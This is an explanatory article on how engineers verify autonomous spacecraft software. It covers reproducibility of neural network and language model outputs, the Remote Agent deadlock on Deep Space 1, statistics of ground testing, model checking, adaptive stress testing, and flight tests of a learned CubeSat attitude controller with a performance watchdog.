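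0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to affect the last digit the computer can store for 10²⁰, so rounding removes it. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains in the result.

A neural network's calculations consist largely of long sums. A small network with fixed parameters, running alone on one processor, normally adds its numbers in the same order every time, so it gives the same output for the same input. If it keeps no memory between steps, engineers can reproduce its command exactly from a single set of sensor readings by running the same program on the same type of processor. This can hold even on a graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations at once. Thinking Machines repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical results.

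Large language models are often less repeatable. They produce text in tokens (words or parts of words), and a user can remove the deliberate randomness by having the model always choose the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines used this setting to give a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

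The cause was batching. A server handles several people's requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the processor divides up its sums. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small differences spread through the layers of a model and from one token to the next until they change the text. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to use the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the same work took 42 seconds with the repeatable version and 26 seconds with the standard software.

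Thinking Machines showed that a typical language model's calculations don't depend on which parallel thread finishes first, although *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had attributed the changing order to thread scheduling. This makes replay easier, because an outside observer could hardly predict thread scheduling, but engineers can record the size of a batch like any other input.

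Different hardware also changes the results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three language models on three types of GPU, using four sets of problems. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test.

Most of the numerical differences were tiny, and they mattered only when two tokens had nearly equal scores. If *g* is the gap between the two highest scores and Δ is the change in that gap from one GPU to another, the model's choice can flip only when Δ is larger than *g*. If this happens with probability *p* at each token, the probability that an answer of *L* tokens diverges somewhere is

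1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is one in 10,000 and the answer is 10,000 tokens long, the probability is 63%. Cooper and colleagues found that increasing precision tenfold reduces flips about tenfold, but that only exact agreement eliminates them. When they fixed the order of the main sums on all three GPUs, the differences disappeared in 11 of the 12 tests. In the twelfth, only 0.08% of the problems still diverged, because of a step whose order they hadn't fixed.

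These differences can affect how well a model performs. Yuan and colleagues tested one model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points with 16-bit arithmetic and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, notes that when the model, software and device are all fixed, checking is as simple as rerunning the model once and looking for an exact match. A space mission could arrange this more easily than a commercial service could, by keeping a duplicate of the onboard computer on Earth and processing one request at a time. Without such precautions, a rerun on the ground may produce a different answer from the one the model gave in flight.

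Cooper and colleagues also ran into a problem much like the one with the asteroid file. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so otherwise identical runs received different prompts on different days. This alone made up to 37.6% of the results differ between GPUs that otherwise agreed, which looked like a hardware effect. They solved the problem by using the same date in every run.

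### Reconstructing what the spacecraft did

When an exact replay isn't possible, engineers can still learn a good deal from partial data. Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024) developed a method for this at JPL, described in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, which has the same main title as the earlier paper by Castano and colleagues. The method first reconstructs what the spacecraft did, the "as-executed" record, and then compares that record with simulated runs. Their test case is a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, with a planning and execution program called MEXEC on board.

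Event records show when each task started and ended, and when it passed through each of six modes from idle to complete. Channels show resource levels, such as battery charge, only at certain times. To fill the gaps, the method uses models to predict how each task affects each resource, then combines these predictions with the measurements using a Kalman filter. Suppose the last measurement put the battery at 80%, and the only task since then should use 2% every ten minutes. After 20 minutes, the estimate is 76%, and its uncertainty grows until the next measurement arrives.

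The record also distinguishes between completing a task and achieving its purpose. If vibration blurs three photographs, MEXEC reports success because the camera carried out every command, but the record lists the overall result as a failure.

The engineers then have to decide whether the record looks normal, but they have no single predicted timeline to compare it with. Castano and colleagues describe a tool that gives operators thousands of predictions, grouped by similarity. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023) summarises the change as "'Nominal' becomes 'in family'". Behaviour is in family if it falls within the range that ground simulations produced, and out of family otherwise.

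Bhamidipati and colleagues compare runs using dynamic time warping, because a harmless delay could make two runs look very different if they were compared moment by moment. The technique comes from speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. Suppose a simulation gives battery levels of 5, 5, 4 and 3, while the spacecraft reports 5, 4, 3 and 3. Compared step by step, they differ twice. Dynamic time warping can match both of the simulated 5s to the single real 5, and the simulated 3 to both real 3s, so the total difference is zero.

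To find the best match, the algorithm fills in a grid:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *C*(*p*, *q*) + min[*D*(*p*−1, *q*), *D*(*p*, *q*−1), *D*(*p*−1, *q*−1)]

*C*(*p*, *q*) measures the mismatch between step *p* of one run and step *q* of the other, and *D*(*p*, *q*) is the lowest total mismatch from aligning the runs up to those steps. For runs of *K* steps, the similarity score is 1 − *D*(*K*, *K*) / max(*D*), where max(*D*) is the largest value of *D*. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

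The method scores tasks and resources separately. The task score depends on how much the periods each task spent in each mode overlap between the two runs. The resource score depends on the difference between resource levels in the two runs, scaled to each resource's permitted range. Engineers can then pick the run with the best average score from the simulated runs that rank highly on both. The settings of that run may give a clue to the conditions the spacecraft encountered, such as whether it detected a plume on Triton.

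For their numerical test, Bhamidipati and colleagues started with one simulated hour containing ten tasks and five resource histories. They made 150 simulated runs from it by adding biases and noise. They also created two runs to stand in for flight data, one that should count as in-family and one that should not. The average scores against the 150 runs were:

| Stand-in for flight | Task score (standard deviation) | Resource score (standard deviation) |
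|---|---|---|
| In-family | 0.78 (0.21) | 0.85 (0.14) |
| Out-of-family | 0.0014 (0.003) | 0.13 (0.033) |

The two cases are easy to tell apart, so the calculation works on clear examples. But the test was easy. The "flight" data were also simulated, and all 150 comparison runs were variations on a single hour. A real planner might respond to a plume by dropping half its tasks and adding others, a much bigger change than noise in the start times. The test also included no borderline cases, so it gives little idea of how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a fault in flight.

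Bhamidipati and colleagues state their main assumption, which is that the ground simulations adequately represent the ways the mission could unfold. If they don't, the spacecraft might produce an out-of-family result just by responding sensibly to something nobody had simulated. An in-family result can also mislead if the simulations and the onboard software share a mistake. The task score also doesn't distinguish between completing a task and achieving its purpose, so the three blurred photographs would count as a match.

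Castano and colleagues propose weighing several explanations for an onboard result. If a detector reports no plumes on Triton, there may have been none, the detector's threshold may have been too high, or the camera settings may have been wrong. Their method uses telemetry from many observations and a model of the detector to estimate how likely each explanation is. They also suggest running the exact onboard code as part of the reconstruction when a planner's reasoning is too hard to model. This improves fidelity but makes it harder for engineers to see why the software made a particular choice.

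### When matching behaviour is enough

Engineers can often check a decision without knowing the system's full internal state. A planner's search depends on its state in many small ways, but engineers can check the finished plan against the mission's rules without knowing which dead ends the search ran into. This is why the Remote Agent's first plan in flight could be correct even though its search had gone differently. The engineers who checked Claude's routes for Perseverance simulated the commands and did not need to reproduce the language model's arithmetic.

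Bernard and colleagues use the asteroid file to argue more broadly that confidence in complex behaviour can come from confidence in its components. The planner had never handled that combination of pictures, but the team had tested how it handled each individual picture goal. They also admit that their unease when the search looked different was much like the objections they had heard from critics of autonomy.

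The argument is reasonable when the components have little effect on one another, but the team's own testing included a case where they interacted. The planner could fail to find a plan within its time limit for certain combinations of three times: the ion engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation window and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The tests covered every pair of parameter values but couldn't reliably find a problem that depended on three.

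A twin can also match the spacecraft's past decisions and still mispredict the next one, because their internal states may differ. Suppose a spacecraft skips an observation whenever it estimates that its battery is below 40%. The onboard estimate is 41%, while the twin's is 59%, so both go ahead with the observation. This lowers the estimates by 5 percentage points, to 36% and 54%. The spacecraft then skips the next observation, but the twin predicts that it will go ahead.

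The engineers could have predicted this if the spacecraft had sent its battery estimate, which would take only a few bytes. But someone has to include that value in the telemetry before the spacecraft makes the decision. JPL's work on autonomous operations found that flight software and ground tool developers need to work closely together to identify such values. Bernard and colleagues recommend designing the telemetry early and using it as the main way to debug the software during testing, so that engineers discover what is missing while they can still add it.

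## Why do faults appear in flight after thousands of clean ground runs?

Some faults occur only by coincidence, such as when a signal arrives at exactly the wrong instant or three quantities take problematic values at the same time. Ground tests can miss these faults because the coincidence is rare or because the conditions that produce it never occur on the ground. The Remote Agent's developers ran into both problems. They had run their software about 3,000 times on Earth, but less than a day after it took control of Deep Space 1, it stopped partway through a plan with the ion engine running.

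### Cheap tests and scarce ones

The Remote Agent had a planner, a diagnosis program, and an executive that carried out the planned tasks by sending commands to the spacecraft. The planner's goals were brief. One was an hour of navigation work every day, and another was at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine.

The team couldn't do most of its testing on the best equipment. Two testbeds contained spare flight hardware, but they were heavily booked, hard to set up correctly and no faster than real time. On one of them, Nayak and colleagues managed only ten runs in four weeks. They therefore arranged their tests in a pyramid, with many runs on cheap computers at the bottom and a few on flight-like hardware at the top. Bernard and colleagues give the totals for the formal tests:

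| Testbed | What it contained | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The planner, with the team's own simple simulators | 269, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | The whole Remote Agent on an ordinary processor, with the same simple simulators | Over 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | A flight processor, the other flight software and the mission's official simulators | 10 |
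| Hotbench | Flight computers and spare flight hardware | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight computers and spare flight hardware | 2 |

The simple simulators could skip long idle periods, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. An automated tool ran scenarios overnight, and a full round of tests took about a week. Nayak and colleagues report that the simple testbeds exposed more than 800 bugs in six months, but Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, count 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months, and Bernard and colleagues list 580 problem reports over two years. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the difference.

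The pyramid relied on the Remote Agent exchanging the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every testbed. If the Remote Agent responded wrongly to a stuck switch, the mistake should show up on a cheap computer as well as on an expensive one. This argument is good for errors in the software's rules but weaker for timing errors, because the simple simulators reproduced little more than the messages and the delays before replies, and skipping idle time probably changed the timing further.

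From January 1999, the team no longer fixed every bug it found. Each fix changed a program that had already been tested several times, and the team had less and less time to repeat the tests. A review board considered 66 proposed changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. The team often left a bug in the code and restricted the flight scenario so that it would not occur.

### The engine that stayed on

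The original flight plan began with a 12-hour run to build confidence, followed by a six-day run. In March 1999, Deep Space 1's managers asked the team to leave the camera on, because they were worried about its temperature, and to limit thrusting to about 12 hours. The team compressed the six-day run into two days. On May 6, an anomaly sent the spacecraft into a protective mode. The recovery took about a week, and the managers decided to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day run.

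The run began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17. The planner produced a correct first plan, even though its goal file differed from the one on the ground. The engineers had arranged for the camera switch to appear stuck, and the Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. The agent turned the spacecraft, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engineers realised that the Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. Telemetry showed that the software was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so the team used low-level commands to get more information from the executive before ending the run. By then, the Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives. The team found the cause by late afternoon.

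### How two threads came to wait for each other

The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them coordinated their work by signalling each other. Havelund and colleagues reproduce the faulty code, with the names changed for confidentiality. Each type of signal had a counter, which went up by one whenever a thread sent that signal. The first thread repeated four steps:

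1. Compare the counter for signal 1 with the value stored last time.
2. If they are equal, sleep until signal 1 arrives.
3. Store the counter's current value.
4. Send signal 2.

The second thread waited for signal 2 and sent signal 1. The counter was meant to catch any signal that arrived while the first thread was busy, but there was a gap between steps 1 and 2.

Suppose the counter and the stored value are both 7. The first thread compares them, finds them equal and moves on to step 2. Before the first thread falls asleep, the processor switches to the second thread, which sends signal 1, raising the counter to 8. The signal would wake a sleeping thread, but the first thread is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect on it. The second thread then goes to sleep until signal 2 arrives.

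When the processor returns to the first thread, the thread resumes where it left off and goes to sleep. The two threads are now in a deadlock, because the first is waiting for signal 1, which only the second can send, and the second is waiting for signal 2, which only the first can send.

The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that the processor must finish before another thread can interfere, but the executive's code didn't have one around steps 1 and 2. With that protection, signal 1 can arrive only before the comparison or after the thread has fallen asleep. If it arrives before, the comparison shows that 8 and 7 differ. If it arrives after, it wakes the thread.

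The deadlock is an example of emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among components and is not specified in any one of them. Both threads executed their instructions, and neither had an instruction to stop permanently. Testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

The gap was also very short. If the gap lasts *δ* and the signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a longer period *T*, the chance of a deadlock on each pass is *δ*/*T*. A gap of 10 microseconds in a period of 0.1 seconds would give a chance of 1 in 10,000.

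But signals in a real computer don't arrive at random. On any one testbed, the same tasks run with much the same timing each time, so the signal might miss the gap in every run. A slightly different workload could shift the timing and make the deadlock much more likely. Havelund and colleagues attribute the clean ground record to how the processor switches between threads, which testers don't control and which is very sensitive to the operating system and the other tasks running.

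### Flying without the patch

The team wrote a patch for the deadlock and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. They built the scenario and tested it with the patch on Papabed overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday, the managers of Deep Space 1 approved the new scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. They also thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, given how rarely it had appeared on the ground.

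The team flew the program with a known fault, even though a fix was ready, because the patch changed the part of the executive that ran the plans, and a mistake in it could have caused a failure that nobody had prepared for. The scenario gave existing code new goals, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the deadlock recurred. The review board had rejected fixes before the flight for the same reason.

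The weakest part of the managers' case was their estimate of the odds, which they based on the same ground runs that had shown no sign of Tuesday's failure. The backup procedure mattered more because it would have worked whatever the odds were.

The six-hour run took place on Friday, May 21. The deadlock did not recur, and the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives despite losing a message about the engine. We can't learn much about the managers' estimate from this one run, since even a fault with a 50% chance of recurring would be absent from half of such runs.

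### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

The figure of 3,000 ground runs comes from Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, whom JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes. If each run has the same chance *p* of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

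(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05
*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% per run. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how often the software runs. It would be a small risk for an experiment that flies once or twice. But Chien reports that Perseverance's planner revises its schedule 16 times a day, and at that rate a 0.1% chance of failure per revision would mean a failure about every two months.

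A fault with a 1-in-3,000 chance of appearing in each run could easily stay hidden:

(1 − 1/3000)^3000 ≈ 37%

Reducing this to 5% would take 9,000 runs. At ten runs every four weeks, even 3,000 runs on the testbed with flight hardware would have taken 23 years.

These calculations assume that the ground runs were independent and that a run in flight is like any run on the ground. Neither assumption fits the Remote Agent well. Bernard and colleagues list formal tests that total about 3,450, close to Muscettola's figure. Nearly half of them ran only the planner on a workstation, so they couldn't have triggered a fault in the executive. Most of the others repeated the same 300 or so tests on successive versions of the software, and a pass by an early version is poor evidence about code that changed later.

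The upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Only 32 of the formal runs used Papabed or a testbed with flight hardware. For 32 independent clean runs, the bound is about 9%, roughly 90 times the bound for 3,000. Counting only those runs probably understates the evidence, since the developers also used these testbeds informally, and Havelund and colleagues mention more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed without a deadlock.

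The failure also suggests that conditions were different in flight. If a fault has the same chance *p* of appearing in every run, on the ground or in space, the chance that it stays hidden for 3,000 runs and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^3000, which is at most about 1 in 8,000 for any *p*. It would be less surprising for one fault to appear if the software contained dozens of similar ones, but a difference in timing on the spacecraft seems a simpler explanation.

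The general problem is easier to see if we separate the conditions from the software's response to them. Let *f*(*c*) be the chance that the software fails under conditions *c*. Then:

failure rate on the ground = Σ *P*ground(*c*) × *f*(*c*)
failure rate in flight = Σ *P*flight(*c*) × *f*(*c*)

Here *P*ground(*c*) and *P*flight(*c*) are the probabilities of meeting conditions *c* in ground tests and in flight. If the ground tests never include some set of conditions, the software could fail every time it meets them without affecting the ground record. Repeating the same tests would tighten the calculated bound without testing the software under those conditions.

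### Gaps in the planner's test grid

The planner's tests had a gap of this kind. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe reducing the planner's inputs to 20 parameters and picking a few values for each. They tested six turn durations, from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, but some of the spacecraft's actual turns could take over an hour.

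The chosen values alone allow about 30 billion combinations, including impossible ones. The team covered every pair of values at least once with just 126 tests. Another 119 tests changed one value at a time from a case known to work, so engineers could easily tell which change caused a failure. Even with automation, running and analysing a suite of 289 cases took six work-weeks, mainly because people had to interpret the results and keep the tests up to date.

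Smith and colleagues found 104 bugs by changing one value at a time, another 25 by testing pairs of values, and 64 more, a third of the total, by other means. One of those 64 depended on the combination of engine start-up time, turn length and time until the next navigation window. The team found it by luck while integrating the planner with other software.

An example with invented numbers shows why this sort of bug is easy to miss. Suppose the planner has trouble when the engine's start-up time plus the turn time exceeds the time until the window by less than five minutes. The testers try start-up times of 10 and 30 minutes, turns of 5 and 20 minutes, and windows 20 and 60 minutes away. Testing all eight combinations would miss the bug. But a start-up time of 20 minutes, a turn of 12 minutes and a window 30 minutes away would trigger it, even though each value is within the tested range.

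The late change to a two-day scenario made such combinations more likely. The six-day version had spare time between activities, so the planner could usually fit in a new task without undoing earlier choices. With less spare time, it had to backtrack, and sometimes it couldn't find a plan before its time limit. Nayak and colleagues count 22 planner problems that went to the review board in early 1999, most of this type. Smith and colleagues, however, write that the new scenario exposed no new bugs.

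In most of these cases, the planner followed its rules correctly. The problem came from how several reasonable constraints combined, so it was emergent in the same sense as the deadlock.

With little time left, the team concentrated on testing whether the planner could always make a new plan if something went wrong partway through the two-day run. A fault could occur in any of the run's 172,800 seconds. Engineers who knew the planner's model well identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of the possible start times, or about 14 minutes in total. The team prepared a procedure for that case too.

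This was a much better use of 88 tests than choosing them at random. But it depended on engineers who understood the planner well enough to know where its behaviour would change, and who did the analysis by hand.

### The same problem on Mars

Perseverance's engineers have faced a similar problem since the rover moved from fixed timetables to its onboard planner. Activity lengths, motor temperatures and battery charge each affect the rover's day in a fairly simple way, but together they can produce a schedule that nobody wrote in advance.

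Parjan and Gaines name this "behavioral uncertainty" as one of the main challenges of testing the planner. They note that engineers tested CASPER, an earlier planner for the EO-1 and IPEX satellites, with typical, extreme and random values. Extreme values can catch a problem like the Remote Agent's long turns if engineers know what the real extremes are. They are less useful for finding a fault that comes from several mid-range values interacting.

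### Checking every order of events

A ground test runs through one order of events, and the testers usually don't choose which. A model checker explores every order possible in a simplified model of the program. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The checker can cover them all because many of the orders lead to the same state, which it needs to examine only once.

In 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN on part of the Remote Agent's executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. The checks explored up to 200,000 states, took no more than 20 seconds each, and exposed five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which occur when threads interleave in an unexpected order, and the fifth made the program do some work twice.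 The developers said testing probably wouldn't have found them.

One of the errors had the same structure as the deadlock in flight. A thread checked for changes, found none, and could then miss a change that came just before it went to sleep. The group recommended a critical section to prevent this. But the developers had not yet written the code that failed in flight when the study ended, and nobody later checked that code in the same way. The group's job was to evaluate the technique rather than to validate the Remote Agent.

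Labor was one obstacle. Building the model had taken about 12 person-weeks, much of it spent translating the program by hand while the developers were still changing it. Checking had taken about one person-week.

After the deadlock, the group tested whether its methods could have caught it. On the Friday of the second run, they received the executive's source code without being told where the error was. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who were given no hints about the suspected error, built a model from those lines and found the deadlock by Sunday.

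This was an impressive result, but the search was narrow. The group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the deadlock by checking the whole program before the flight.

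A clean result from a model checker also applies only to the model. Havelund and colleagues made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that the simplifications preserved every error. A model can contain wrong assumptions about the spacecraft, too. If the engineers had assumed in the model that no turn lasts longer than 20 minutes, the checker could have explored every possible order of events without checking an hour-long turn.

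### Searching for likely failures

Randomly chosen tests spend most of their time on ordinary conditions. Adaptive stress testing uses a second program to choose the disturbances in a simulation, learning from each run how to bring the system closer to failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the aim as finding the most likely path to a failure. If *a*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, the search tries to maximise

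*P*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × *P*(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *P*(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

over all the sequences that end in a failure. This stops it from choosing a long series of absurdly unlikely events.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a search program looks for failures in simulation. The program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator applies it and lets the software respond. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether the software failed. The search program converts this into a numerical reward and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to improve its later choices. If a run ends without a failure, the program usually receives a penalty based on the "miss distance", a measure of how far the system was from failing.

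For the Remote Agent's planner, the disturbances could have been longer turns and slower engine starts, and the miss distance could have been the time left when the planner found a plan. A search might then have found the three-way interaction by following runs in which the planner had less and less time left, without using any information about the planner's internal workings. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the approach to aircraft software, with a reward that accounts for both the severity and the likelihood of a failure.

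The deadlock would have been harder to find because the threads work normally until they stop, so there is no obvious measure of how close a run came to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without such a measure, a search rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. They overcame this in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian by using Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for problems where rewards give little guidance. It is unclear how well the algorithm would work on a spacecraft's full flight software.

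The search is also limited to faults the simulator can reproduce. If the simulator doesn't model thread switching or turns longer than 20 minutes, more searching won't find faults that depend on them. Engineers also can't calculate the 95% bound from a search that finds no faults, because its runs aren't independent or typical of flight.

Lee also describes a version that looks for conditions in which one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use it to compare a patched program with the original. That would have been useful to the Remote Agent team on that Tuesday night, though a ten-hour deadline might not have left enough time for a thorough search.

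JPL has worked on related methods for spacecraft. *Architecting and Verifying Autonomous Systems using Digital Twins* (Elaasar, Rouquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a project to search for sequences of faults and other unusual events that stress an autonomous system. Three of the project's members had worked on building, testing or checking the Remote Agent. In an earlier study, JPL combined a formal hazard analysis with an efficient way to generate tests, tried this on plans to run the MEXEC program on a small satellite called ASTERIA, and found potential issues. Starting from hazards could help engineers decide which conditions to include in the test grid, although they still have to think of the hazards. More recently, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites work on combinatorial and adaptive stress testing for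 space.

### Testing in flight

Muscettola saw the deadlock as an example of why the team had tested the Remote Agent in space as well as on the ground. A flight test uses the real computer with its real workload, files and timing, including details nobody thought to put in a simulator. Within one week, the flight revealed a mismatched goal file, the deadlock and a lost message.

Flight tests provide very few runs. After one clean run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%. Engineers also have to choose a time when the spacecraft can survive a failure. Deep Space 1 ran the Remote Agent while cruising, two months before its asteroid encounter, and a single command from the ground or from the onboard fault protection could shut the software down. To check this protection, the team had deliberately made the software use too much memory, processor time and downlink capacity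 in ground tests.

These precautions also limited what the flight could test. The team couldn't count on real faults occurring during the experiment, so they simulated the Remote Agent's camera failure and three other faults with false readings. The flight tested whether the software would respond properly to those readings, but not whether real faults would have produced them.

JPL took similar care with Perseverance's planner, at first letting it control the rover only for short trials. A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions if a trial goes wrong, but a spacecraft descending through an atmosphere can't, so its landing software has to work the first time it runs under real conditions.

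## How well do ground tests predict the flight behaviour of learned controllers?

In the few flights so far, ground tests have predicted fairly well where a learned controller would end up pointing a spacecraft, but much less well how long it would take. The evidence is thin. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that most of the testing had taken place in simulation, with only two demonstrations in orbit. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation and several partners reported a third, on a CubeSat, in October 2026.

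### Learning inside a simulator

All three controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that adaptive stress testing uses to look for failures. At each step of a simulated manoeuvre, the network receives the spacecraft's state and outputs a command. The simulator computes what happens next, and the engineers' formula scores the result. For InnoCube, a small German satellite, the formula gave points for turning towards the target and took points away for spinning too fast.

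Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to raise its average total score over many simulated runs:

*J*(*θ*) = average of (*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …)

Here *r*ₜ is the score, or reward, at step *t*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In flight, the same parameters will give a different average because the real spacecraft doesn't respond to commands exactly as the simulated one did, a difference called the simulation-to-reality gap.

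Some gap between simulation and flight is almost inevitable, because training can take millions of runs and the simulator has to be simple enough to run quickly. InnoCube's network trained for a billion one-second steps in its last round alone, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

Training can also widen the gap, because it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, even if that behaviour works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if simulated wheels respond instantly, a network may learn to brake at the last moment, and then overshoot when real wheels respond late.

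Engineers usually guard against simulator errors by varying the simulator at random during training, so that the network doesn't depend on one exact set of conditions. This works well for errors in the properties they thought to vary. InnoCube's engineers varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% about each axis, although their final estimate of it differed from the design value by at most 2.5%.

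### A CubeSat that had to look away from the Sun

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* gives the most thorough account of testing a learned controller on the ground and then in orbit. The spacecraft was a 6U CubeSat, a satellite built from six units of about ten centimetres each. It had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. As the satellite orbited the Earth, the Sun moved towards the chosen direction and the two requirements conflicted.

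The network chose waypoints, in this case directions for the satellite to turn to, and the conventional attitude control system drove the wheels to make the turns. This made the ground engineers' job easier, because the network didn't command the hardware directly.

The team trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite's motion and ran thousands of tests on the same model, including adaptive stress tests. They then tested it in a more detailed simulator. After that, they did ten processor-in-the-loop runs, in which the network ran on the spacecraft's type of processor while a separate computer simulated the satellite. For eight hardware-in-the-loop runs, they added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board and a set of reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by speeding up or slowing down.

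The ten processor runs exposed two problems that the team had not found in thousands of less resource-intensive runs. The network was issuing waypoints too often, before the satellite had settled from its previous turn, so the team reduced the rate. The team also found a mistake in how the waypoint commands were calculated.

The test could show whether the satellite kept up with the network's commands because the simulator responded to them. Engineers often test software on a flight processor by feeding it recorded data and checking that it produces output on time. The satellite's recorded motion stays the same whatever the software does, so this kind of test would not show the satellite falling behind if a network demanded a new direction every second.

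In orbit, the network kept the sensor on target while the Sun was far away and turned the satellite aside as the Sun approached, as the engineers intended. The sensor stayed outside the 45-degree limit. The simulated attitude was mostly within 5 degrees of the real one. The largest differences occurred while the satellite was settling after large turns.

An error of 5 degrees is small compared with limits of 30 and 45 degrees, but it could still determine whether the satellite breaks a limit. If a simulation shows the sensor passing 48 degrees from the Sun, the real sensor might pass at 43 degrees, which would break the 45-degree limit.

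### Agreement after the fact

The team made these comparisons after the flight, taking the satellite's actual starting conditions from the flight data and rerunning the test with them in each ground set-up. The close match therefore shows that the models could reproduce the flight once its starting conditions were known, but not that anyone had predicted it.

The team write that an exact prediction of flight behaviour is "nearly impossible" because it would require knowing the satellite's initial state precisely, days or weeks in advance. They think tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the range of behaviour to expect.

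That seems right, but a range can be tested too. Engineers could simulate *n* plausible sets of starting conditions before the flight, record the highest and lowest value of some quantity, such as the largest pointing error, and see whether the flight falls between them. If the flight really is like the simulated runs, each of the *n* + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that the flight falls outside the simulated range is then

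2 / (*n* + 1)

If the simulations are accurate, a flight has a 0.2% chance of falling outside the range of 999 simulated runs, so a result outside that range would be strong evidence that the simulations were wrong. With eight runs on hardware, the chance is 22%, and the same result would mean little. In either case, a flight inside the range would be weaker evidence that the tests were accurate, especially if the range was wide.

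The comparison after the flight is still useful because it separates errors in the model from errors in the assumed starting conditions. Given the right starting conditions, the simulation mostly matched the flight, so a poor forecast for a similar flight would probably come from not knowing those conditions in advance.

### A warning from inside the network

The CubeSat team also built BetterNet, a watchdog. A watchdog is a monitor that warns when a controller's performance is likely to degrade or when its situation is unlike those in its tests. BetterNet reads the network's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between its inputs and its output.

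Before the flight data came in, the engineers ran the controller through the more detailed simulator and recorded its activations and how well it met the two requirements. They fitted a statistical model to these records to estimate, from a new set of activations, the probability that the controller will meet both requirements. The model also gives an outlier score, which rises when the activations are unlike those in the simulated records.

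When the team applied BetterNet to the data from orbit, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so the warning came nearly six minutes early. The outlier score stayed low throughout, which suggests the flight resembled the simulations.

A six-minute warning would give a spacecraft enough time to reschedule an observation. However, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* reports an evaluation on mission data rather than a live trial on board, and it covers only one missed requirement. To judge an alarm, operators would need to know how often it sounds when nothing goes wrong, which they can't learn from a single success.

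The network was also right to give up the pointing requirement in order to avoid the Sun. BetterNet predicts whether the requirements will be met, not whether the controller is choosing well.

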